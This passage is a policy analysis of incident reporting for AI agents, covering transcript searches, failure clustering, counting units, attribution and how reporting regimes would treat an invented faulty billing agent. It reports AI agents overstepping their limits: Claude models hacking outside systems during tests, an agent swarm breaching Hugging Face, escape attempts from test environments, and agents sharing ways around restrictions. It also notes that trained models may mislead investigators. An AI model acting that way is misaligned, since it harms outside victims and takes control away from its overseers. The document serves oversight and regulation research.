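The January hack shows how much the discovery date depends on the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read and did during a task. The scan found three incidents but missed some transcripts. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident.

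The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, about one in 120 million transcripts, and no others of similar or worse severity.

That rate covers only grave cases. Anthropic found the visa applications later in September, and the search result does not show how many other minor episodes there were. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models' behaviour, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

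### Do agents' failures cluster?

Most of the statistics in drug safety and quality control are simplest when cases are independent. Agents that work together may not fail independently.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attackers as a swarm of hundreds of agents that coordinated on a message board. By contrast, Anthropic reports that the four hacks by Claude models all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and that a misconfiguration had connected those tests to the open internet.

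Failures can therefore cluster because agents communicate or because they share a faulty environment. These cases are too few to show how common either cause is.

Clustering makes a count much less reliable. Suppose a company runs 1,000 teams of ten agents every week, and on average 1% of the agents misbehave:

| | Agents fail independently | All ten agents in a team fail together |
|---|---|---|
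| Expected failures per week | 100 agents, in about 96 teams | 100 agents, in 10 teams |
| Typical variation (one standard deviation) | About 10 agents | About 32 agents |
| Alarm at three standard deviations | 130 | About 195 |
| Chance of an alarm in a week when the average rises to 150 | About 95% | About 12% |

If the company assumed independence and set the alarm at 130, clustered failures would trigger it about one week in seven even though nothing had changed. An alarm set correctly at 195 would usually miss a 50% rise.

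Tests before release have the same problem. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent agents with no failures would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000. If the 3,000 agents were in 300 teams whose members always behaved alike, the test would rule out only a rate above about 1 in 100.

Clustering also complicates rules that link events by their root cause. If one agent posts a way around a restriction on a message board and 40 others use it, the root cause could be the post or the model's tendency to follow such posts. A company that named the post as the cause could treat a later cluster, started by a different post, as unrelated.

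### What should count as one failure?

There are at least four candidates for the unit of count, and each needs different data:

| Unit | What it covers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One step with an outside effect, such as submitting a form | A complete log of steps, and a way to tell real effects from simulated ones |
| Run | One attempt at a task, from the instruction to the end | A transcript with a run number, linked to any other agents that took part |
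| Deployment | One organisation's use of the agent | A list of deployers, and reports from each |
| Model version | Every use of one release of the model | The version number in every deployer's records |

The number of failures depends heavily on whether they are counted by action, run, deployment or model version. The visa case is 20 failures by action and one by deployment. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents, so it could be hundreds of failures by run, but it is two by model version.

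The number of actions is a poor measure of severity, even though an action is the easiest unit to define when it has a clear outside effect. An AI agent may take thousands of actions, most of them harmless, to break into a computer system, while a single action could delete a hospital's records.

Counting runs is better than counting incidents for estimating failure rates. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) treats these as a single incident, and a database of incidents would record one. A developer deciding whether to repeat the exercise would want the failure rate, which was 21% under conditions that included internet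 access and no cyber safeguards.

Runs can vary greatly in length, however. If an agent pays 1,000 invoices in one run and makes a serious error in one of them, 100% of its runs have failed. If it starts a new run for each invoice, the failure rate is 0.1%, though the loss is the same. Companies would also have to report the number of tasks or actions, or they could lower their rate by splitting the work into more runs.

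Counting by deployment suits a regulator that supervises hospitals or banks, because it already knows them and can ask for reports. But this method counts a business with ten customers the same as one with 10 million. It also fails for open-weight models, since nobody has a full list of the organisations that run them.

Counting harm by model version is the best way to find a shared fault, because it combines the duplicate orders from all 5,000 shops. But an agent's behaviour depends on more than its model. The same version might be harmless when it can only read documents and dangerous when it can send payments. Frequent updates would also keep restarting the count.

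A regulator could calculate any of the four totals from a log that recorded each action along with its run, deployer and model version. Somebody would have to store the log for a long time, and it could reveal private information about the agent's users.

### Tracing an act to an agent

Even a perfect log is of no use until somebody connects it to the harm. This is difficult because the victim and the company hold different information. The victim usually has a time, a network address and perhaps the text of a message, while the company has the model version, the run and the instructions.

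For five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the public knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was. Hugging Face at least recognised the attacker as an agent, whereas a police officer reading a false tip on a web form would have little reason to suspect that an agent had sent it.

Tracing an AI agent's actions is harder when no large company holds the logs. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads (cited in Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). If somebody released such a worm, investigators would have to rely on evidence from the infected machines.

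Investigators also have to establish why the agent acted. US federal guidance distinguishes between an agent that oversteps its limits on its own and one that follows instructions planted by an attacker, for example in the text of a web page. Both can have the same effects on the victim, so the victim's records won't show which occurred. Asking the agent may not help either. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise the problem.

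Identifying the agent does not settle who is responsible. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US law on hacking requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to apply when an agent acted by itself. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objects to describing agents as "going rogue", because this treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the Hugging Face breach possible. Agents have what Singh and Samir Passi call "delegated discretion", the freedom to choose how to carry out a task. A company grants that freedom, so an incident report should record both what the agent did and what the company allowed it to do.

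### Proposals for new reporting rules

Most of the 2026 proposals would require reports before anybody suffers serious harm. They differ on who should report and what should trigger the duty.

California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois cover developers of the most advanced models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that these developers also report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for rules on which data they must preserve and more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents. Under its proposals, independent investigators would examine the more serious cases, and developers would have to plan repairs that somebody later checks.

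Matias and Zhang think the focus on frontier developers is the problem. New York's RAISE Act covers models based on the computing power and money used to train them, and they argue that these criteria can't account for agents. A cheap model with access to a company's bank account may be riskier than an expensive one that only answers questions. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting where it works, and collect reports from the whole supply chain, including deployers.

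Matias and Zhang's approach suits diffuse harm better because it would reach the shops with the duplicate orders. It would also be much harder to run, since a small shop has no incident team and, as they note, no standards for AI incident reports exist yet. They propose infrastructure that makes reporting easier.

*What triggers a report.* In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, although it had opposed the original law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face breach well but would probably exclude the visa applications, since the website was public and the model obtained nothing confidential.

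The federal government has a broader definition. In mid-October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two US security agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". In Hoefer's account, these are cases in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines a control near miss and sets up channels for reporting both to the three agencies. Under the guidance, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes before they restart a system.

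| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Agent that overcharges customers within its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws such as SB 53 | No, according to California | No | No |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Federal "control incident" | Yes | Probably | No |
| White House statement | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because it does not define "incident" |

These triggers are weakest in the last column. They respond to agents that exceed their limits, but an agent can slightly harm millions of people while staying within them.

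#### Is reporting compulsory?

The Super Intelligence Force called disclosure "not optional" but named no penalty or enforcement mechanism. Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord committing them to controls and audits. The task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. For now, the federal duty seems to rest on political pressure, which may work well on a few large companies but hardly at all on others.

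#### Would regulators drown in reports?

Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, and the total included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The total is large because companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its testing environment in 1.5% of runs, though Anthropic had designed those tasks so that escaping was the only way to finish them.

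Suppose a company has 10,000 near misses a year. Reading each report for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, or a year's work for about three people. Investigating each near miss for two days would take about 90 people. Regulators would therefore have enough staff to sort near misses but not to investigate them all, and companies would need the same staff time before they filed anything.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could reduce the burden by combining and anonymising minor cases in periodic reports, and by sending only a short notice of urgent cases until they have dealt with them. They think a relaxed timetable may be acceptable even for events like the Hugging Face breach. That may be true of a report to a regulator, but an organisation that an agent has broken into needs to know at once so that it can change its passwords and check for damage.

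Periodic totals would work only if companies counted near misses the same way. A company that counted by run and reported 400 could look safer than one that counted by action and reported 9,000, even if its agents behaved worse.

#### Candour and punishment

A useful report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. In its statement, the White House makes this conflict worse by demanding immediate disclosure while warning that it will not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate repairs. A company that has just discovered a four-month-old episode would have to admit the delay in its report.

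GovAI recommends pilot schemes for safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and frankly. The protection would need limits, since a company could otherwise report a harm mainly to avoid liability for it. It could cover reports of near misses and leave victims' claims for actual harm untouched. This would be hard to apply to diffuse harm, because a company may not know whether 10,000 small errors hurt anyone until someone adds them up.

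## How would each counting rule classify the same agent failure?

This section compares the counting rules using an invented case. A company sells a billing agent to 2,000 small firms, such as gyms and language schools, in three EU countries. Each firm uses it to bill 1,000 customers a month. In January 2027 the provider installs a faulty update, and the agent starts adding a late-payment fee of 6.50 euros to the bills of some customers who paid on time. Fourteen months later, an accountant who works for several of the firms notices the same odd fee at all of them. By then 400,000 customers have each paid it once, for a total of 2.6 million euros. Each firm has overcharged 200 customers and holds 1,300 euros of their money.

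The results also depend on a few assumptions:

- The fault strikes evenly, so each firm overcharges about 14 customers a month, by 93 euros in total.
- Before the update, the agent got 0.1% of bills wrong for assorted reasons. That is one bill a month at each firm and 2,000 a month altogether.
- One overcharged customer in 200 complains to somebody, which makes 2,000 complaints, or about one per firm.
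- The provider's turnover is 20 million euros a year, and a typical firm's is 600,000.

Nobody wrote these rules for billing agents, so they apply only by analogy. The "provider" column shows what would happen if each rule bound the provider and counted all 2,000 firms together.

| Rule | One firm | Provider | When the provider crosses the line | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount of 500 (US medical records) | No: 200 people | Yes: 400,000 people | First day | Provider |
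| DORA | Depends on the reading | Yes | First week | Provider |
| NIS2 recurrence rule | No: about €560 in six months | Yes, if it pays the refunds | Third month | Provider |
| Bank loss floor, each refund separate | No: €6.50 | No: €6.50 | Never | Whoever pays |
| Bank loss floor, refunds grouped | No: €1,300 | Yes: €2.6 million | 2028, when it books the cost | Whoever pays |
| Drug-safety seriousness test | No | No | Never | Customers and firms |
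| Reporting ratio on complaints | No: too few complaints | Yes, if complaints name the agent | First month or two | Whoever collects complaints |
| Trend reporting for devices | Only if it checks its bills | Yes, if it checks a sample | First month | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | Never | Provider |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Never | Model developer |

The provider crosses six of the ten thresholds. A single firm crosses no threshold set at a fixed number of people or euros, but it could cross two thresholds that depend on its own size or past error rate. The only two laws in the table written for AI apply to neither the provider nor the firm.

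The dates show when a complete count would have crossed the threshold. Under the first five rules, nobody would have made that count until the accountant noticed the fee. Only the reporting ratio and trend reporting could have revealed the fault.

### How one fault becomes 2,000 small ones

The US health department (HHS, 2009) describes a smaller case in which a breach at a contractor affects 800 patients, 450 from one hospital and 350 from another. Neither hospital reaches the threshold of 500, so each can report its share in its annual return instead of notifying HHS at once. Under the same rule, a failure affecting 400,000 people across 2,000 firms, with 200 at each, would produce 2,000 separate log entries. If the firms learned of the fault in March 2028, the regulator might not receive the entries until March 2029, and its staff would then have to notice that they all concerned one supplier.

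The division also slows the warning to customers. A contractor has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, and the hospital then has another 60 days, unless the contractor legally acts on the hospital's behalf. Customers of the billing agent could therefore wait 120 days after the provider discovered the fault.

Under DORA, the EU's rule for IT incidents at financial firms, the classification depends on whether the faulty update is one incident or each wrong fee is its own. If the update is one incident, it crosses the duration threshold because it has lasted far more than 24 hours. By August 2027 it has also affected more than 100 of the firm's 1,000 customers, which crosses the 10% threshold. Crossing two thresholds makes the incident major, assuming that billing counts as a critical service. If each wrong fee is its own incident, the recurrence rule adds up only those within six months. The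 total is about 86 customers and 560 euros, which crosses no threshold. The recurrence rule also exempts microenterprises, and many of the 2,000 firms would be that small.

The first reading seems better because the fault was in place the whole time. The percentage matters here because the European Commission wanted thresholds that reflect a firm's size, and 10% of a gym's customers can be a small number of people. But if every firm applied that reading, the regulator would receive 2,000 reports about one update.

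DORA's counting rule understates the harm when applied to the provider. It counts a company's own clients, and includes third parties only if the contract explicitly makes them beneficiaries of the service. The provider's clients are the 2,000 firms. The fault affected all of them, so the provider would cross the 10% threshold, but it might report 2,000 affected clients instead of 400,000.

Under NIS2, the general cybersecurity law, the classification depends on who pays for the refunds. The European Commission's *Article 3 Significant incidents* (2024) counts compensation to customers towards a company's loss. If the provider pays for all the refunds, any six months of the fault cost it about 1.1 million euros, more than twice its limit of 500,000. If the firms return the money they should never have received, the provider may lose very little. A single firm would reach its own limit, 5%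 of turnover, only if its turnover were less than about 11,000 euros a year.

Bank rules have the same weakness, although their guidance on grouping is clear. BIS (2024), which hosts the Basel Committee, tells banks to enter all losses with a common root cause as one event, such as when a bank reimburses many customers for fraud after a data leak. A faulty update is just as clear a cause, so a provider that paid the refunds would have one loss of 2.6 million euros. A firm's 1,300 euros would stay below the 20,000-euro floor even after grouping. A firm that made the refunds itself in March 2028 would count only about 1,100 euros, because refunding the January and February fees within the same year leaves that year's accounts correct.

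### Rules that small overcharges can't trigger

The drug-safety test is based on the outcome for one patient. Losing 6.50 euros is far less severe than a hospital stay, so this failure would be non-serious even if it affected 400 million customers. However, EU drug rules also require companies to report non-serious cases within 90 days. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a regulator would have received the complaints about this fee in the first half of 2027.

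Article 73 of the AI Act probably doesn't apply, because billing software is unlikely to be high-risk. If it did apply, the fault would be a "malfunction", which the European Commission's draft guidance defines to include any function that doesn't perform as intended. But a malfunction must be reported only if it leads to one of the four serious outcomes, and a small fee probably doesn't. Overcharging customers in three countries might also be a widespread infringement, but the draft wouldn't require the provider to report it without a serious incident.

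The failure is even further from qualifying under SB 53. The duty falls on developers of frontier models, so the company that sells the agent is covered only if it also trained such a model. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the kinds of conduct that can count towards a catastrophic risk. One is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be theft, including theft by false pretence, if a human did it. An agent that charges false fees unsupervised comes close to that, although theft normally requires intent. The amount is a larger obstacle, because at 6.50 dollars each, the agent would have to overcharge roughly 150 million people in a single incident to pass the 1 billion dollar threshold.

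The billing agent is an ordinary product, so these results support Mengesha and colleagues' complaint that mandatory reporting duties for AI remain narrow and fragmented.

### Rules that could find the fault

The reporting ratio compares products by the share of their complaints that concern one problem. In the poll that Wei and Heim cite, 10% of consumers with a product problem told a government agency. At that rate, 200 of the 2,000 complaints about the fee would reach an agency, or 14 a month.

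If the public body files the cases under the firm that sent the bill, it will probably find nothing. The standard screen requires three or more cases per firm, and the chance that at least one of the 2,000 firms has that many is only about one in four.

Now suppose it files the complaints under the name of the billing software. In the first month, 14 of the 18 complaints about this agent, or 78%, are about wrong amounts. If wrong amounts make up 20% of 10,000 complaints about other billing software, the ratio is 3.9 and the chi-squared statistic is about 37, both above the screen's thresholds of 2 and 4. The results differ only because of one field on the complaint form, which customers can't fill in unless the bill names the software.

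Trend reporting compares the agent's performance with its own past performance and doesn't need complaints. Suppose the provider checks a random 1,000 of the 2 million bills each month. It expects one wrong bill and, under the usual three-standard-deviation rule, investigates if it finds more than four. With the fault, about 15 would be wrong, so the first monthly check would almost certainly find the problem. At the old error rate, this test would raise a false alarm about once in 23 years.

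A gym could run the same test, but it would have to check all 1,000 of its bills every month, and it bought the agent to avoid that work. The provider can cover 2,000 firms with the same effort.

Some human checking is probably necessary. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An automated monitor might well treat a wrong late fee as normal, because the agent produces a correctly formatted bill and the payment goes through.

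Even then, the provider could argue that the device rules don't require a trend report, because a fee of 6.50 euros doesn't outweigh the value of automatic billing. If the fault had been in the agent from its first day, the provider might also have treated 1.5% wrong bills as the normal rate.

### The same overcharge, noticed four years late

Suppose the provider replaces the faulty version in February 2028 for an unrelated reason, and nobody discovers the fee until March 2032.

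The delay hardly changes which rules apply. The reporting deadline in breach law runs from discovery, so the headcount rule would still require a report. DORA measures an incident from the earliest trace in the logs, and its six-month window is based on when the errors occurred, so a company could still add up errors from 2027. Under the bank rules, the provider would record the cost in 2032 and keep it in the ten-year average until 2041. The provider's first figure would probably be too low, since large operational losses can keep growing for years after the first report, according to ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* (2026).

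The delay affects the data. HIPAA requires organisations to keep their breach logs for six years, but a log contains only what somebody noticed at the time, so the firms' logs would be empty. If one firm in five had closed by 2032, 80,000 customers would have no firm to ask for their combined 520,000 euros. The provider might be the only company with their names, and it may have deleted them.

Both detection methods would also identify the wrong version of the agent. A newspaper story in 2032 might prompt thousands of people to complain at once. A comparison with other products or with the agent's recent past would then suggest a fault in the 2032 version, which bills correctly. To avoid this, the complaint form would need to record the date of the bill as well as the date of the complaint.

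### Twenty filings sent to the wrong office

In the last version of the case, the billing works. The agent also files tax returns for its firms, and one night it sends 20 returns to the wrong tax office. Staff there send them back a week later, after the deadline. The tax authority waives the penalties, so nobody loses money.

Rules that count money would not register this failure, because no money was lost. Gomez and colleagues left a separate threshold for economic loss out of their criteria because it would exclude every harm that isn't financial. If the twenty returns contained personal data, an equivalent of HIPAA would have the firms include them in their annual reports, since they fall far below its 500-person threshold. The bank rules would treat the episode as a near miss. In drug safety, only the open category of "other medically important events" offers a model, and an AI version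 would need a similar category for acts that matter even when nobody is hurt.

DORA reverses the result of the billing case. An incident crosses the reputation threshold if it leaves a firm unable to meet regulatory requirements, and the data threshold if it does so by affecting the confidentiality or availability of the firm's data. Missing a tax deadline because the return went elsewhere arguably crosses both, so each of the 20 firms could have a major incident, provided that filing supports an important function. The provider has met its own legal duties and only 1% of its clients are affected, so it crosses only the duration threshold unless the press reports the mistake or several firms complain.

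Trend reporting would flag the misdirected filings at the provider. If the agent normally misdirects one return a month, 20 is far above any reasonable limit. But the staff of the wrong tax office would find out first, and they have no duty to report anything and may not know that an agent sent the forms. The AI Act and SB 53 would require no report, much as current laws required none for the 20 stray visa applications that worried US officials.

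### How well each regime fits

The ratings below are judgements about how well each regime would work for agents like this one. "Good" means the regime would work roughly as it stands, "fair" means it would work under some conditions, and "poor" means it would mostly fail.

| Regime | Catches diffuse harm | Catches delayed harm | Resists splitting | Uses data someone holds | Keeps false alarms bearable |
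|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach headcount | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| DORA | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| NIS2 recurrence rule | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Bank loss data | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Drug-safety seriousness | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Reporting ratio | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Trend reporting | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | Good |
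| AI Act, Article 73 | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| SB 53 | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |

The breach headcount's ratings depend on whether the regulator counts people separately for each fault or across all faults. If it counts them per fault, as breach law does per breach, a company can lower the count by splitting one fault into several. Counting everyone who received a wrong bill, whatever the cause, removes that advantage, but ordinary errors reach 500 people about once a week. A thousand providers of this size would then file about 48,000 reports a year with nothing unusual wrong.

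DORA handles that choice better because it groups errors by root cause. It loses a point for delay because logs may not survive, and another for splitting because a company can name several causes or let the six-month window pass. Its percentage thresholds would also lead small firms to file duplicate reports. NIS2 shares the root-cause rule, but the European Commission's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) adds up only financial loss, so diffuse harm to customers counts only when it costs the company money.

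Bank loss data is fair on diffuse harm for the same reason. Its protection against splitting one loss into several smaller ones is a little better than it looks, because BIS expects an independent review of how a bank groups its losses, and a supervisor may require more capital from a bank whose data falls short. That second safeguard wouldn't work for a software company, which has no capital requirement.

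One grave case is enough to meet the seriousness test, so a company gains nothing by splitting up its cases. The test is the best of the nine for rare, severe harm, but it is useless when the harm is a small fee. Article 73 has similar strengths, and it places the duty on the provider, who can look across all its customers. Article 73 rates poor for diffuse harm, but it would rate fair for discrimination, because the Commission's examples of discrimination are patterns across many decisions.

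SB 53 keeps false alarms low mainly by requiring very few reports. It rates poorly on splitting because it has no rule for linking incidents.

Trend reporting has the best ratings overall, but it is weak at detecting harm that appears late or has been there from the start. The reporting ratio is better at finding a fault present from the first day because it compares the agent with other products. However, no public body has complaints sorted by AI system, so there is no data yet for calculating the ratio.

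The data column also doesn't show whether the party holding the data has a reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers can see most hazards first but have the least reason to report them. In the billing case, the provider holds the data for almost every row and would be reporting a fault in its own product.

### What carries over to agents

#### Lists of victims

Breach law relies on someone knowing who the victims are, which is possible because the stolen file contains their names. This also works for a billing agent, since each wrong fee appears on a named customer's bill, but not for an agent that gives bad advice to anonymous visitors or one that sends a false report about a stranger.

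HHS has considered a case in which a storage company loses boxes of medical records and can't tell whose they were. HHS still expects the company to notify the hospital without waiting for a list of affected patients, and to send the names later. This approach also suits AI agent failures.

Under NIS2, a company that can't count the affected users must use its estimate of the possible maximum, whereas under DORA it estimates from comparable periods. For an agent the maximum is safer, because a new kind of failure has no comparable period. The maximum would overstate most incidents, so the report would need to make clear to the regulator that the figure is an upper limit.

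#### Versions

Regulators can add up reports on a drug over many years because a tablet from 2027 is chemically the same as one from 2029. But suppose the billing provider updates its agent every month and the fault remains after each update. The 200 official complaints then fall across 14 versions, about 14 for each, and the screen still works. If only 20 people had complained, most versions would have one or two complaints, below the minimum of three, even though the total for the fault was well above it.

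The AI Incident Database's concept of a variant could help. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) defines a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. The definition has no time limit, so it would group all 2,000 firms' errors under one entry, but somebody has to decide whether an updated agent is still the same system. Cause is a better test for counting harm, because the same fault can survive an update.

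Gomez and colleagues separate technical, capability and contextual root causes and give them different time windows. That seems sensible for agents, because a faulty update lasts only until the provider replaces it, while a model's weakness at reading due dates may last through several updates.

Updates can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives overwriting training data, modifying log files and disabling monitoring tools as examples. The billing fault isn't a serious incident, so the provider could repair the agent the same afternoon and delete the old version. Customers need most faults repaired quickly, so requiring providers to keep a copy of the old version would be better than requiring them to wait.

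#### Whose loss?

Bank rules count the firm's own loss, which is a poor measure of an agent failure that harms customers. The rules also group losses by root cause and record separate dates for when a loss occurred, was discovered and was entered in the accounts. Both practices would work for agents, because neither depends on who lost the money. A regulator could ask the provider to record customers' losses in the same format.

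#### Witnesses

All the regimes assume that reports come from people or companies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also treats agents as a source of reports, because they may witness events that nobody else sees. It points out that a company running one agent wouldn't see the effects of harmful code that its agent passed to another. In the billing case, a customer's own bookkeeping agent could compare the late fee with the payment date and report the mismatch. If even 5% of the customers had such an agent, there could be 20,000 reports instead of 2,000 complaints. But agents built on the same model might all misread the same bill, so a regulator couldn't treat 20,000 matching reports as independent.

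### The case for high thresholds

There are good reasons for high thresholds, even though the billing case can make them look like a mistake. The Commission reads Article 73 narrowly to filter out reports that need no action, and Wei and Heim also warn against overloading the system. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that reports about general-purpose AI will probably exceed what supervisors can handle.

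The billing case supports them at the level of the firm. If each firm spent half a day on a report, at a cost of 150 euros, the 2,000 reports would cost 300,000 euros, more than a tenth of the money at stake. A regulator who spent half an hour reading each one would need about 1,000 hours, or seven months' work for one person. All the reports would describe the same fault, which a single report from the provider could have described better.

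High thresholds also make sense if another authority deals with the smaller cases. Legislators narrowed SB 53 to catastrophic risks partly to answer its opponents, and an emergency office isn't the right place for complaints about late fees. Consumer law already forbids false charges. But a consumer agency would see the same 200 scattered complaints, and it might not see a pattern without the provider's total.

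Some evidence suggests that reporting duties reduce harm even when most individual losses are modest. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Aniket Kesari, which found that mandatory reports of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there had not reported thefts even when the encryption key was stolen too. The study also found that consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An AI reporting duty might have a smaller effect than these data breach laws.

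The Commission's first aim for Article 73 is an early warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". Filtering incidents one at a time works against that aim, because each incident in the billing case is trivial. Applying the filter after the provider has added up the incidents would spare 2,000 firms the paperwork and still give the regulator one report.
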